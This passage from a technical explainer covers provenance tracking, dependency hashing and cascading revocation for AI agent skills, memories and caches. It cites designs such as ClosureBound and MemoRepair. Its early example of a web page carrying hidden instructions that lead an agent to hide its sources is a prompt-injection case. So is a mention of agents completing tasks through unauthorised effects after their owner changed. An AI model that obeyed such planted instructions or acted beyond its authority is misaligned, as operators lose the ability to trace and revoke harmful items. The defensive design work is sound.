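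An attacker could also exploit a record that the agent writes. A web page could contain hidden instructions telling the agent to create a tool and leave the page off the tool's list of sources. If someone later revoked the page, the search would not find the tool. Zep ignores claims about verification strength for a similar reason.

The runtime also could not have detected the colleague pasting `fetch_rates` into another repository. Its signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If an attacker steals the key, every record signed with it becomes doubtful.

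### Which of the 40 items were parents?

The list of parents is the hardest field to fill in, because the runtime can record what the agent read but not what it relied on. Suppose that 40 items were in the context window, the text available to the model, when the agent wrote `fetch_rates`: 6 skills, 17 memory notes, 12 web pages and 5 tool outputs. The agent relied on three of them. It learned from the documentation page how to request rates, copied a loop from `retry_download`, and took the order of two currency codes from the note m0. That note had the codes the wrong way round, so the tool swaps the currencies.

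If the record lists all 40 items as parents, revoking m0 will reach the tool, but so will revoking any of the 37 items that had no effect on it. If each item independently has a 1% chance of being revoked in a given year, the chance that at least one revocation reaches the tool that year is about 3% with three parents (1 − 0.99³) and about 33% with 40 (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

The difference grows with each generation. If the agent also had 40 other items in context when it made each of those 40, the tool has up to 1,640 recorded ancestors and will almost certainly be caught in a revocation within the year. If only each item's three true parents are recorded, the tool has at most 12 ancestors and about an 11% chance of being caught.

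The runtime could instead ask the agent to cite its sources. The agent might name the documentation page and `retry_download`, which it opened on purpose, but forget the note that settled one small detail. Revoking m0 would then leave the faulty tool in use. *MEMOREPAIR*'s tests suggest that even occasional omissions matter.

In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in an assistant's memory of simulated people's lives. A typical item was a list of someone's important contacts, which a model had worked out from calendar entries using that person's own definition of "important". One version of the memory rebuilt an item whenever anything new arrived in one of that item's sources, such as the calendar. It invalidated at least 99% of the items whose correct value had not changed, so it rebuilt nearly everything.

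A second version watched only the records the model had cited and others in the same thread or group. It missed 16.9% of the items whose correct value was different after the underlying records changed, and 32.4% after people changed their definitions.

These figures probably overstate the problem for revocation. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant, or stopped being relevant, after the model wrote the item. For example, a new meeting can make someone an important contact, but a list of parents written before the meeting can't include it. A revoked parent, by contrast, already existed when the agent used it.

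Deletion is a closer comparison, and citations missed only 0.4% of the changes deletions caused. But most of the affected items came from a single record, which is easy to cite. The miss rate was 10.4% for items calculated from many records, which are more like a tool written with 40 items in context. There were so few of these cases that the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 27%.

Invalidating too much wastes computing time, and the rebuilt items may also be wrong. In the same experiments, none of the four open-weight models correctly rebuilt more than 25% of the changed items that depended on a person's definitions.

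Some designs allow over-invalidation. In *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), several agents share a memory, and the backend records the lineage. When an agent writes a memory based on a message, the new entry inherits the identifiers of every memory the agent retrieved and every source visible to it. It also inherits their access restrictions, so usually only agents with access to all the restricted sources can read it. An entry with many parents is therefore less widely available, even when nobody revokes anything. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 synthetic tasks but cleared the graph after each one, so the tests don't show what happens as ancestors accumulate over months.

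Without reliable edges, an operator might search for items that resemble the revoked one. *PACMI* (2026) illustrates the risk with an agent that learns a hotel is sold out. The agent has another memory that resembles the outdated one but doesn't depend on it. Invalidating by similarity would demote that memory, while following the recorded dependencies leaves it active. A similarity search would also miss a descendant that looks nothing like its parent, such as a program that copied one currency code from a note.

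In principle, the runtime could test each item by removing it from the context and running the task again. That would take 40 extra runs for one tool, and models can give different answers to the same prompt. The test would also fail if two notes contained the same error, since removing either one alone would change nothing. Some clues can narrow the list without rerunning the task. A skill is less likely to be a parent if the agent saw only its name and description than if the agent opened its full text. A long string that appears in both an input and the new tool is strong evidence of copying.

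Storing both lists is probably best. PROV already has separate terms for them, *used* for everything the agent read and *wasDerivedFrom* for the likely parents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, similarly separates the full graph of a run from a smaller view showing which evidence supports which claims.

An operator can then choose a list based on the reason for the revocation. If m0 is an honest mistake, it makes sense to revoke along the *wasDerivedFrom* links and check the other items later. If someone planted m0, the operator should withdraw everything made in a run that used it and restore items as they pass inspection. Most of the withdrawn items will turn out to be harmless, but withdrawing them does little more than delay their use.

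### What other systems record

Existing systems store parts of this record. The table shows what each one provides for the three fields that matter most in a search.

| System | Agent | Prompt | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep Agent Skills | the deployed agent, but not the model that wrote the skill | missing for the model that wrote the skill | cited events |
| PraisonAI | missing | missing | missing |
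| Graphiti | missing | missing | source documents and messages |
| Hu and colleagues | missing | missing | source tasks, but not parent skills |

PraisonAI, a Python framework for building agents, adds five fields to a skill that an agent creates: a flag marking it as agent-made, the creation time, the number of uses, the time of the last use and the number of edits. These help an operator find unused skills. But the flag doesn't identify the agent, and none of the fields link the skill to the prompt or to earlier items. If `retry_download` proved malicious, an operator could list every skill that agents had created since its release but would have to inspect them all.

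PraisonAI also writes the usage count into SKILL.md, so the file changes each time an agent uses the skill. A hash of the whole file would stop matching after one use, even though the instructions were the same. A system that relies on content hashes should keep such counters in a separate file or leave them out of the hash.

Graphiti, Zep's open-source software for building memory graphs, keeps better records of where each fact came from. *How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory* (Zep, 2026) gives the example of a patient's penicillin allergy, which a model extracted from a hospital record, a laboratory report and a chat message. Graphiti keeps these sources, called *episodes*, word for word and stores a list of them with the fact. A single source field would lose two of the three, and searching for the fact's wording wouldn't recover them because the model wrote a new sentence. When Graphiti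 merges two entries for the same person, the merged entry keeps the episodes of both.

If someone deletes the chat message, the allergy stays because two episodes still support it. A fact with no other episode disappears. This rule works when each episode is enough on its own to support the fact. But a model can also combine episodes, for instance by calculating a price in euros from a dollar price in one and an exchange rate in another. In the notation of provenance polynomials, the euro price has the support pr (both episodes are needed), while a rule that keeps a fact as long as one episode remains treats it as p + r (either is enough). Deleting the exchange rate would leave the euro price in the graph, even though the dollar price alone can't justify it.

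The list also includes episodes that contradicted the fact, so a program has to separate these from the ones that support it. When an episode is deleted, Graphiti doesn't rewrite the summary of a person or thing that other episodes still mention, so the summary may still contain information from the deleted episode.

Hu and colleagues record the task that each skill came from and the task behind every later edit. They store each version as a commit in Git, a version-control system. They don't record which model or prompt was used to write each version. This matters little in their experiment, where one model wrote all the skills, but it would matter in a store that stays in use across several model releases.

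The task of origin is also an incomplete record of where a skill came from. In the runs with GIMP, an image editor, 43.3% of skill retrievals were of a skill from a different task. A skill created after such a run may therefore have been influenced by another skill, although its record names only the task.

An operator could partly reconstruct these links from the retrieval log, which records the version of a skill that each run received. A program can list the runs that received a revoked version, then the skills that the system created or edited from those runs. These skills would be possible descendants, since the log doesn't record whether an agent followed the instructions it retrieved.

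## ClosureBound: finding a skill's dependencies and checking them at each use

The provenance record of `fetch_rates` lists what the agent used when it wrote the tool, but not what the tool relies on each time it runs, such as the website that supplies the exchange rates or the package that reads the website's reply. These can change or be revoked after the runtime signs the record. Skills have the same problem, because a skill's folder and signature can stay the same while a helper skill outside the folder gets a new version.

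*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents ClosureBound, a design that addresses this gap. In the paper's example, a user authorises version 1.3 of a skill, `invoice-pay`, to make one payment to a vendor. At that point the skill relies on the helper skill `bank-wire` 2.1, the package `iban` 4.0 and a particular release of the bank's payment service. But `invoice-pay` doesn't fix the version of its helper, so it later receives `bank-wire` 2.2, which calls an analytics service and changes the recipient of the payment. The user approved neither change, yet the signature on `invoice-pay` still verifies because nothing in its folder has changed.

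In another version of the example, no file or service changes. The agent makes the payment through a command-line program, and the policy that limits payments doesn't recognise the command as a payment.

### One hash for everything a skill can reach

A skill's *closure* is the skill and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. To find it, ClosureBound starts at the skill and follows each dependency in turn. The result is a graph with eight kinds of node: skills, instructions, files, packages, tools, models, services and descriptions of permitted effects. Each edge also has a type, such as *imports*, *executes* or *invokes*.

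This search runs in the opposite direction from the one that found the descendants of `fetch_rates`. An operator who revokes `iban` doesn't have to know which skills use it, because each runtime detects the revocation the next time it runs one of them. The method doesn't affect items a skill has already produced, such as c1 and m1, or copies that run outside the system.

Each node has a record with its location, version, content hash and *epoch*, a value that changes when, for example, an operator redeploys a service. The record also covers settings that affect what the node loads, since a skill may need different packages on different operating systems. ClosureBound then reduces the graph to a single hash:

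1. Hash each node's record.
2. Hash each edge, including its type and the hashes of the two nodes it joins.
3. Treat nodes that depend on each other in a loop as one group, and hash the group's nodes and edges together. Any other node forms a group of its own.
4. Hash the links between groups.
5. Sort the hashes from steps 3 and 4, and hash them together with the hash of the starting skill.

Because of the sorting, the order in which ClosureBound finds the dependencies doesn't affect the hash. Including the edges matters because the risk can change while the list of nodes stays the same. If `invoice-pay` used to call a package through a sandboxed helper and now also calls it directly, the new edge changes the hash. Replacing `bank-wire` 2.1 with 2.2 changes one node, every edge that touches it and therefore the final hash.

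### The grant and the final check

A trusted service issues the user's approval as a *grant*, which states the task, the permitted recipient and amount, the expiry time and the hash of the closure. Nobody can edit a grant, so a new version of any dependency needs a new grant. The agent also can't combine limits from different clauses of a grant. If one clause allows a $500 bill payment to vendor A and another allows a $50 refund to customer B, the agent can't pay customer B $500.

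ClosureBound checks the grant twice. When the agent prepares the payment, the system computes the closure, describes the payment in a standard form and reserves the right to make it once. Immediately before the payment becomes durable, the system computes the closure again and compares its hash with the one in the grant. It also checks the expiry time, the recipient, the amount and whether the agent has already used the reservation. If everything matches, the system releases a one-use token, which the receiving service must check against the request it receives.

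Suppose the agent prepares the payment at 10:00 and `bank-wire` 2.2 replaces 2.1 at 10:01. At 10:02 the final check produces a different hash and blocks the payment. The system lists the nodes and edges that changed, so that someone can review them and issue a new grant. If the connection fails after the request has gone out, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate, because the bank may have paid and an automatic retry could pay twice.

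ClosureBound describes a payment in the same standard form whether it is made through the bank's interface, a web form or the command line, so the same limits apply. If ClosureBound can't determine from a shell command who will be paid and how much, it refuses the command or confines it to a sandbox whose worst possible effect the user has authorised.

Revoking a dependency is harder to detect than replacing it. If someone finds a flaw in `bank-wire` 2.1 and revokes that version, its bytes and content hash stay the same. The final check catches the revocation only if a trusted source reports it, for instance by giving the helper a new epoch.

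### What the guarantee assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that an old grant can't authorise a changed closure, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The graph includes everything that can influence a protected effect, or encloses it in something larger with a fixed identity, such as a container.
- Every protected effect passes through the check, which describes it correctly.
- Versions, epochs and revocation status come from trustworthy and current sources.
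- The final check and the use of the reservation happen as a single step, so nothing can change between them.
- Nobody can forge the hashes or signatures.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. An agent opens a skill's files only as it needs them, a script may install packages while it runs, and the instructions may call for another skill, so the full list of dependencies may not exist when the user gives approval. ClosureBound refuses to proceed if it finds a dependency it can't identify, but it may proceed if it misses one entirely.

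Remote services are a weak point even when the graph includes them. Many expose only their address and the format of their requests and replies, not which program is running there. The exchange-rate website could start returning swapped currencies in the same format, and the hash wouldn't change. A stable hash also doesn't mean that a skill is safe, because a skill that was malicious when the user approved it will pass every later comparison.

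### What public skills reveal about their dependencies

Zhu and Wang audited 549 public skills, 19 from Anthropic's repository and 530 from OpenAI's. Of these, 526 included files other than SKILL.md, but only 21 of those gave every file's full path in SKILL.md. In 67 skills, at least one link led outside the skill's own folder, so copying only the folder leaves the linked file behind. None of the 549 declared a "dependencies" field, which the format doesn't define, so a program can't simply read a list of a skill's dependencies.

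The audit only compared text. An agent may load a file that SKILL.md never names, or ignore one it names, so the figure of 21 doesn't measure how many closures a good search could recover.

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for that in *Skills Are Not Islands*. They built a program that looks for dependencies in a skill's metadata, prose and code, and ran it on 1,434,046 public skills. Only 1.40% had a metadata field that could declare dependencies, but the program found at least one direct dependency in 36.60%. External services were the most common kind (22.25% of all skills), followed by packages (15.48%) and other skills (8.92%).

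Many dependencies were indirect. A skill named `windows-95-web-designer` declares three other skills and no packages, but it brings in 1,754 packages through those three. Similarly, 1,495 skills declared `rimraf`, a package that deletes files, and another 5,160 inherited it through skills they reuse. Someone who revoked `rimraf` and then searched each skill's own text for the name would miss more than three quarters of the affected skills.

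Known problems spread in the same way. In the collection, 194 skills reached skills that public reports had labelled malicious, 26 of them only through a dependency. Of the 3,413 skills that used `axios`, a package that attackers had compromised, 3,345 had inherited it. These skills weren't necessarily running the compromised release, because their install instructions often didn't specify a version. A skill that doesn't specify a package's version can start or stop using a bad release without anybody editing the skill.

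Among skills with dependencies, 30.41% had at least one loop in their dependency graph. One collection contained 140 skills about Bitcoin custody that refer to each other. An operator who revokes one skill in such a group may have to repair or withdraw the rest.

Identifying the revoked skill is a separate problem. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other, and 99.31% of those differ in content from their namesakes. A revocation list based on names would therefore block many skills that nobody meant to revoke. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has a coding agent whose *revoke_skill_dir_trust* function uses the folder's path instead. This is precise on one computer, but a copy in a different folder has a different path. A shared list would need content hashes to catch even exact copies.

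On hand-labelled examples, the program in *Skills Are Not Islands* found 98% of the direct dependencies in 500 skills and 93% of the dependencies in 100 larger, multi-step graphs. That is good for a survey, but ClosureBound's guarantee requires every dependency that could affect the result. If the program had an independent 93% chance of finding each dependency, it would have only a 48% chance of finding all the dependencies of a skill with ten (0.93¹⁰).

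Jia and colleagues recommend that developers publish lockfiles, which record the exact version and source of each dependency. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, which generates a lockfile automatically. It looks for a combination of versions that satisfies both the dependency requirements and a set of security limits, which took a median of 27 milliseconds for graphs of 1,000 nodes. A lockfile would have kept `invoice-pay` on `bank-wire` 2.1. But if someone later revokes 2.1, `invoice-pay` will stay on it until a person or program updates the lockfile, so a lockfile doesn't replace a check at the time of use.

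### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested ClosureBound on 40 invented cases. The system stopped the unsafe action in all 32 cases that involved one. It also gave the right answer in the other eight, which were legitimate and included a payment at exactly the permitted limit and an updated dependency with a new grant.

They also ran weaker versions of the design on the same cases:

| What the system checks | Unsafe actions allowed (of 32) |
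|---|---|
| The skill's own identity | 26 |
| The full closure, when the skill loads | 20 |
| The effect, just before it becomes durable, but not the closure | 16 |
| The closure and effect during preparation, but not again at the end | 8 |
| Everything, including the final check | 0 |

The table usefully illustrates what each check adds, but the percentages mean little. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the program, and each weaker version fails on the cases that need the check it lacks.

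A program then explored every state that a simplified model of the system could reach. The model had two versions of the closure, two service epochs and a few other choices, which gave 84,608 states and 530,752 transitions between them. None broke the safety rules. When any one of six protections was removed, the program found a violation.

No language model chose the actions in either exercise, and the system didn't contact a real package registry, bank or other remote service. A full evaluation took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, but that excludes network lookups of current versions, which would probably take most of the time in practice. Zhu and Wang haven't released the program, so others can't yet repeat the tests.

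Tests on working agents provide some evidence for the general idea of a final check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that after the owner changed without notice, five models mostly completed their service tasks through unauthorised effects. A check at the moment of the effect enforced the declared policy in the systems tested and added at most 0.63 milliseconds to the average median delay. However, this check tests whether the agent still has authority and doesn't search a skill's dependencies.

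### Sending notices or checking a list

A revocation can reach an agent in two main ways. The operator can *push* a notice to everyone who holds the revoked item, or each agent can *pull* the item's current status from a list before using it. In either case, something still has to enforce the revocation. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that none of five agent-memory systems reliably withheld facts marked as revoked.

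Pushing revocation notices is fast when it works, and it requires no work between revocations. But the operator needs to know which agents hold the item, and will miss one if its influence edge wasn't recorded. An offline agent won't receive the notice, and if the operator waits for every agent to confirm, one offline agent can hold up the revocation.

Pulling doesn't require a list of holders, but agents must check a revocation list at every use. If an agent can't reach that list, it must either stop working or rely on an earlier result. ClosureBound makes it stop, which is sensible for a payment but could be excessive for a skill that formats text.

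*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares these approaches with permissions that expire after a fixed time or a fixed number of uses. In one simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per time step after an operator had revoked its permission.

| Method | Setting | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| Push a notice | arrives after 5 steps | 500 |
| Check the list at intervals | every 23 steps, plus a delay of 1 | 2,400 |
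| Permission expires with time | after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Permission expires with use | after 50 operations | 50 |

In the first three rows, the number of unauthorised operations is the agent's speed multiplied by the delay, so an agent that works ten times as fast performs ten times as many. With a limit on uses, speed makes no difference. The simulation largely confirms this arithmetic, but the ranking depends on the chosen settings. For example, checking every three steps would have allowed fewer unauthorised operations than the pushed notice. Parakhin also points out that 50 operations can do very different amounts of harm, and an attacker would choose the most harmful ones.

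The methods work well together. An operator can push notices to known holders, require a fresh check before payments and other actions with serious effects, and make every permission expire quickly in case an agent misses a notice.

### A five-minute permission and a two-minute call

Suppose that at 12:00 an agent renews its permission to use `fetch_rates`, and the permission lasts five minutes. An operator revokes the tool immediately afterwards. Each call takes two minutes and saves its result at the end.

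| How the system enforces the revocation | Latest start of a call | Latest saved result |
|---|---|---|
| The permission expires | 12:05 | 12:07 |
| A pushed notice arrives after three seconds and blocks new calls | 12:00:03 | 12:02:03 |
| The agent checks the list before each call | 12:00 | 12:02 |
| The system checks the list before saving each result | 12:05 | 12:00 |

With expiry alone, the exposure is seven minutes, because a call that starts just before 12:05 can run for two more minutes. Shortening the permission to one minute would reduce the exposure to three minutes, but reducing it below the length of a call requires a check before saving, however short the permission is.

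In the last row, calls can still start until 12:05, but the system discards their results. Such a call may send private data to a website while it runs, unless the system also requires a check before sending data. Combining the last two methods avoids most of this risk and the wasted work.

Cancelling the running call at 12:00 may not stop it, because cancellation is often only a request. A second paper by Zhu and Wang, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), gives the example of a controller that cancels a task, revokes its access token and sees the local process exit. A queue has already accepted a message from the task, so a worker on another machine can still complete the operation. In the paper's scripted tests, neither cancelling the task nor blocking new authority at the source stopped an effect that was already scheduled. The effect failed only when the receiving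 service also refused requests that relied on the revoked authority.

The protocol reports success only when it has accounted for every such message, and it treats a timeout as an unknown result. If two users have authorised a shared worker and one authorisation ends, the worker can continue under the other, but it must explicitly switch to it. Otherwise, it could use the second user's permission to finish the first user's revoked work.

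### Revoking a signer

Sometimes the problem is with whoever signed a skill, such as when an attacker steals a publisher's signing key. If each record names the signer, an operator can easily find the publisher's skills, but agents may already be using some of them.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a runtime that loads a skill only if its signer is on a trusted list. The runtime locks this list at startup, before it reads any outside input, so that malicious text can't cause an agent to add a signer. It also fixes the set of loaded skills for the rest of the session, so if a publisher discovers that its key has been stolen, sessions already running will keep using its skills.

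The paper proposes that the runtime evict these skills at the next check, which happens whenever the agent tries to call a tool, instead of letting them finish, but it leaves the details as an open problem. The runtime could use existing ways of revoking certificates, such as published lists, online status checks and short lifetimes, to detect that a signer is no longer trusted, but removing a skill from a running session needs more work.

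One obstacle is the lock, which blocks removals from the list as well as additions. The runtime could allow only removals, but then anyone able to forge a removal could disable an agent's skills. Another obstacle is that the agent may keep following the evicted skill's instructions, which are still in its working text. The runtime could treat the rest of the session as unverified, which in this design means asking a person before every irreversible action.

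Eviction can also interrupt a task halfway, for example after the agent has reserved stock but before it has paid. Finishing the task requires trusting the skill for longer, while stopping means someone has to cancel the reservation.

Finally, the operator has to decide which signatures to reject. If the publisher's signing key was stolen in June, the skills signed in March are probably sound, and evicting them would cause needless disruption. But the thief can sign a skill in July and date it March, so the operator can safely keep the older skills only if an independent log shows when each signature first appeared.

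## MemoRepair: withdrawing everything derived from a revoked item

ClosureBound can stop an agent from calling `fetch_rates` after someone revokes it, but it can't stop the agent from reading the swapped currencies in table c1 and note m1. To deal with those, a system has to search forward from the revoked tool.

MemoRepair, a method from May 2026, works across an agent's whole memory store. When an item is revoked, it withdraws all the item's recorded descendants at once, tries to build replacements, and puts a replacement into service only if it passes a test. The paper, *MEMOREPAIR*, covers cached outputs, summaries, skills and trained weights, so the method is probably the closest equivalent for agents to System R's cascading REVOKE.

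### The influence graph

MemoRepair represents the store as a graph of items. A label marks each item as a record, a cached output, a summary or a skill. A second label marks each skill as a prompt, a chain of tool calls or a set of trained weights.

The graph also has semantic edges, which only help the agent find related items. MemoRepair follows only influence edges to find what a revocation affects, so a note that merely resembles m1 stays available.

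A repair begins with a set F of items that are no longer valid, which are the roots of the search. The event can be a deletion, which removes the roots, a correction, which supplies replacements for them, or a migration, which changes an interface that stored items rely on. For example, the exchange-rate website might start to require a different date format, which would break every stored call that uses the old one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this problem "schema drift" and reports that systems rarely track the versions they would need to detect it.

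The affected set is

C(F) = everything that a search can reach from F along influence edges, including F itself.

If F contains only `fetch_rates`, C(F) contains the tool and its four recorded descendants but not the copy k1. MemoRepair treats everything outside C(F), and any replacements a correction supplies, as valid material for repairs.

An item goes into C(F) even if it has a second support. As in delete-and-rederive, the system uses the other support only afterwards, when it tries to rebuild the item.

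Wang and colleagues search in the opposite direction. When an agent retrieves an item from their multi-agent shared memory, the backend traces the item's ancestors and lowers its trust score if any of them is poisoned. This avoids searching for descendants at revocation but requires tracing ancestors at every retrieval. Neither method catches an item with a missing provenance edge.

### Withdrawal before repair

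After computing C(F), MemoRepair takes these steps:

1. Withdraw every item in C(F), so that agents can't use any of them during the repair.
2. Assign each descendant one of four fates: recompute it, regenerate it, adjust its weights or remove it.
3. For each descendant that it might rebuild, list the other replacements that must exist first.
4. Choose which replacements to build, weighing their value against their cost.
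5. Build the chosen replacements, starting with those that others need.
6. Test each replacement and return it to service if it passes. If it fails, it stays withdrawn, along with everything that needs it.

The fate depends on the type of item.

| Fate | Which items | How MemoRepair tests the result |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | outputs that a program can reproduce exactly | it runs the computation again and compares |
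| Regenerate | summaries, prompts and chains of tool calls, if enough valid material remains | it checks the format and runs regression tasks, and it runs chains in a sandbox |
| Adjust weights | skills stored as trained weights, if the records show which training data to forget | it checks what the model has forgotten and what it still does well |
| Remove | everything else | no test |

If an operator corrects `fetch_rates`, MemoRepair can recompute c1 with the new version, provided the website still supplies the same historical rates. It then regenerates m1 from the new c1. If the new table fails its test, m1 stays withdrawn, even though nothing is wrong with the way the agent writes notes.

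If the operator deletes the tool without supplying another, no program can recompute c1, so MemoRepair removes the table. The note m1 loses its only input, so it can't return either. `price_report` can return only if the store holds enough other material to rebuild it, such as a second source of exchange rates. For w1, MemoRepair relies on a separate technique for adjusting weights, and the paper doesn't claim that this erases the 40 training runs exactly.

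When two notes cite each other, neither can be rebuilt first, because each needs the other's replacement. MemoRepair marks such items as impossible to rebuild, so both stay withdrawn. This prevents a revoked claim from surviving through a loop, but it also keeps harmless loops out of service. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, makes a similar criticism of deletion methods based on derivation graphs, which rely on the graph having no loops even though agents that delegate work to each other can create harmless ones.

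Withdrawing first also reduces what agents can do during the repair. In a test without this step, repairs took 52% as long, but every affected item stayed available throughout. That might be acceptable for a skill that formats text, but even a short delay in withdrawing a tool that sends payments could be expensive.

*PACMI* describes a gentler alternative, which labels affected memories without hiding them. If new evidence replaces a fact, the fact becomes "superseded", a claim that rests on it becomes "needs verification", and a decision based on that claim becomes "historical-only". The agent's search ranks these memories lower for questions about the present and favours the superseded and historical-only ones for questions about the past. Keeping the old text can help answer questions about the past. In PACMI's tests, a method that rewrote outdated memories in place answered only 42%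 of these questions correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

An operator who uses MemoRepair should therefore keep the withdrawn version of c1, in case a customer asks which rate the agent used in a March quotation. Labels are a poor defence against malicious text, though, because an agent that retrieves the text may follow it regardless of its label.

### Cached outputs and their keys

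Agents save tool outputs because they often repeat calls. In *ToolCaching*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that more than 40% of the tool calls in a movie-recommendation dataset were repeats. A web search typically takes 0.7 to 2 seconds and costs about $5 per thousand calls, so reusing results can save time and money.

Their system saves answers to requests for information but never the results of commands, such as sending a message. Each saved answer expires, by default after one minute for real-time data, five minutes for computed results and an hour for facts that rarely change. A language model decides which category a request belongs to, and it identifies such features correctly nearly 90% of the time.

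An expiry time limits how long a cache can serve a wrong answer but is a poor substitute for revocation. If the model classifies exchange rates as facts that rarely change, agents could receive the swapped currencies for up to an hour after someone corrects the tool. The note m1 could last much longer, because when c1 expires, anything an agent has already copied from it remains.

A bigger problem is the *cache key*, the label under which a cache stores an answer and later looks it up. Suppose the key consists of the tool's name and the details of the request:

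`fetch_rates | EUR to USD | 3 March 2026`

After the correction, an agent asks for the same rate. The key is the same, so the cache returns the old answer and the corrected tool never runs. If the key includes the version, the agent's request becomes

`fetch_rates version 2 | EUR to USD | 3 March 2026`

and the cache has no answer stored under that key, so the tool runs. A content hash is safer than a version number, because someone might change the code and forget to change the number.

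Programmers dealt with the same problem in tools that build software. Bazel, for example, stores the result of each build step under a hash that identifies the step, so users can reuse each other's results. According to VirtusLab's *What Makes a Cache Hit*, the hash covers the source files, generated inputs, command and relevant settings, as well as the compiler and other tools that the step uses. A new compiler therefore produces a new hash even if the source code hasn't changed.

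An agent's cache needs the same coverage. If `fetch_rates` uses a package to read the website's replies, a new version of the package can change the result even though the tool's own code stays the same. A hash of everything the tool depends on, like the one ClosureBound computes, would detect the new version. But if the hash included something that changes at every use, such as PraisonAI's usage counter, the cache would be useless.

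If an input that can affect the result is missing from the key, the system is reusing "a guess", as VirtusLab's *Hermeticity* puts it. The exchange-rate website is such an input, since its operators can change its program without telling anyone. Answers from remote services therefore need an expiry time as well as a good key.

The same risk applies when an agent caches intermediate steps of its own work. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes such a cache for agents that analyse data. The cache avoided about 79% of calls to a language model, partly because templates were repeated. The paper warns that saved results could become outdated when a charting library or a database's layout changes.

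Including the version in the cache key prevents future mistakes but doesn't remove old entries. The answer from version 1 remains in the cache, and an agent that still uses version 1 can receive it. If the operator revokes the tool without replacing it, there is no new version to ask for, so the cache has to refuse every entry from the revoked version. It can do this only if each entry stores the version in readable form, because nobody can recover the version from a hash of the whole key.

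### Rebuilding with a program or a model

Withdrawing an item is useful only if the replacement is better or the item is harmful enough to do without. Xu and colleagues separate these questions. For items whose correct value has changed, they write a memory's accuracy as

(1 − m)r + ma,

where m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is the share of rebuilt items that are right, and a is the accuracy of the items it doesn't rebuild. If the memory catches every change, m is zero and the accuracy is r. If it misses every change, the accuracy is a. Catching changes is therefore worth r − a, which can be close to zero.

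This happened when a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, rebuilt items after people changed their definitions of terms such as "important contact". Invalidating the items raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because the model's new answers were about as bad as the old ones. Recomputing the items exactly raised accuracy by 26.9 points.

A stronger model can do much better if it reads every relevant record, but this can take many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly rebuilt 91.8% of the changed items that depended on such definitions when it could read all of those records, compared with 97.3% for exact recomputation, and it needed up to 44,357 tokens for a single item. When it could read only a selection of the records, it got 50.0% right.

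The model can also write a program once and run it whenever the item needs rebuilding. After records changed, programs written by Qwen3.5-9B achieved about 70% of the improvement that exact recomputation did on items that depended on definitions. On simpler items, though, the programs were 15.1 points less accurate than the model itself after deletions, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed. An agent that saves a table or summary should therefore also save the program that produced it, and the program should check that its inputs still exist.

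MemoRepair tests each replacement to catch bad ones. When *MEMOREPAIR* used only a format check, 88.6% of the bad replacements passed. With only regression tasks, 29.8% passed, and with the full set of tests, none did. According to the paper, a replacement can still pass every test and be wrong in a later situation. For example, a new m1 with swapped currencies would pass the format check, and would fail a regression task only if the task compared it with a known rate.

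### Choosing what to repair

Rebuilding everything can cost more than it is worth. MemoRepair therefore gives each possible replacement a value w and a cost c, and chooses the set with the highest total of

w − λc,

where λ determines how much the cost matters. In the main tests, λ is 0.3. The choice has to follow one rule, which is that a set containing a replacement must also contain every other replacement it needs.

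Suppose an operator has corrected `fetch_rates` and the system considers three replacements, with invented values and costs.

| Candidate | Value w | Cost c | Score w − 0.3c | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: a new c1 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.7 | nothing |
| b: a new m1 | 5 | 4 | 3.8 | a |
| d: a new `price_report` | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | nothing |

Agents read the note m1 often but rarely open the table, so a has little value of its own. Candidate b would be the best choice alone, but under the rule it can't be chosen without a. Together, a and b score 3.1. Adding d lowers the total to 2.6, and building nothing scores zero, so the best choice is a and b, which leaves `price_report` withdrawn. A method that judged each candidate separately would reject a and then be unable to build b.

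The result depends on λ. At 0.1, all three scores would be positive, so MemoRepair would build everything. Above about 0.69, even a and b together would have a negative combined score, so every item would stay withdrawn.

Three candidates allow only eight sets, so one could try them all. Thirty candidates allow more than a billion. MemoRepair avoids this by turning the choice into a *minimum cut*, the cheapest way to separate two points in a network of pipes. It builds the network as follows:

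- Add a start point s and an end point t.
- For each candidate with a positive score, add a pipe from s to the candidate, with a capacity equal to the score.
- For each candidate with a negative score, add a pipe from the candidate to t, with a capacity equal to the score without its minus sign.
- If one candidate needs another, add a pipe of unlimited capacity from the first to the second.

In the example, the pipes are s→b (3.8), a→t (0.7), d→t (0.5) and b→a (unlimited). A cut groups each candidate with either s or t. Its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that run from s's group to t's group, and the candidates in s's group are the ones to build.

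| Candidates grouped with s | Pipes cut | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | s→b | 3.8 |
| b | b→a | unlimited |
| a and b | a→t | 0.7 |
| a, b and d | a→t and d→t | 1.2 |

The cuts for the remaining sets all have capacities above 3.8. The smallest cut groups a and b with s, which matches the answer above. A cut's capacity includes the score of each good candidate it leaves out and the size of the negative score of each bad one it includes. This equals the sum of the positive scores minus the total score of the chosen set, here 3.8 − 3.1 = 0.7. The smallest cut therefore gives the highest score, and the pipe of unlimited capacity rules out any set that breaks the rule.

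Standard algorithms can find a minimum cut quickly in large networks. *MEMOREPAIR* credits the technique to a 1976 paper. Mining engineers use it to plan open pits, where they can dig out a valuable block only after removing the blocks above it.

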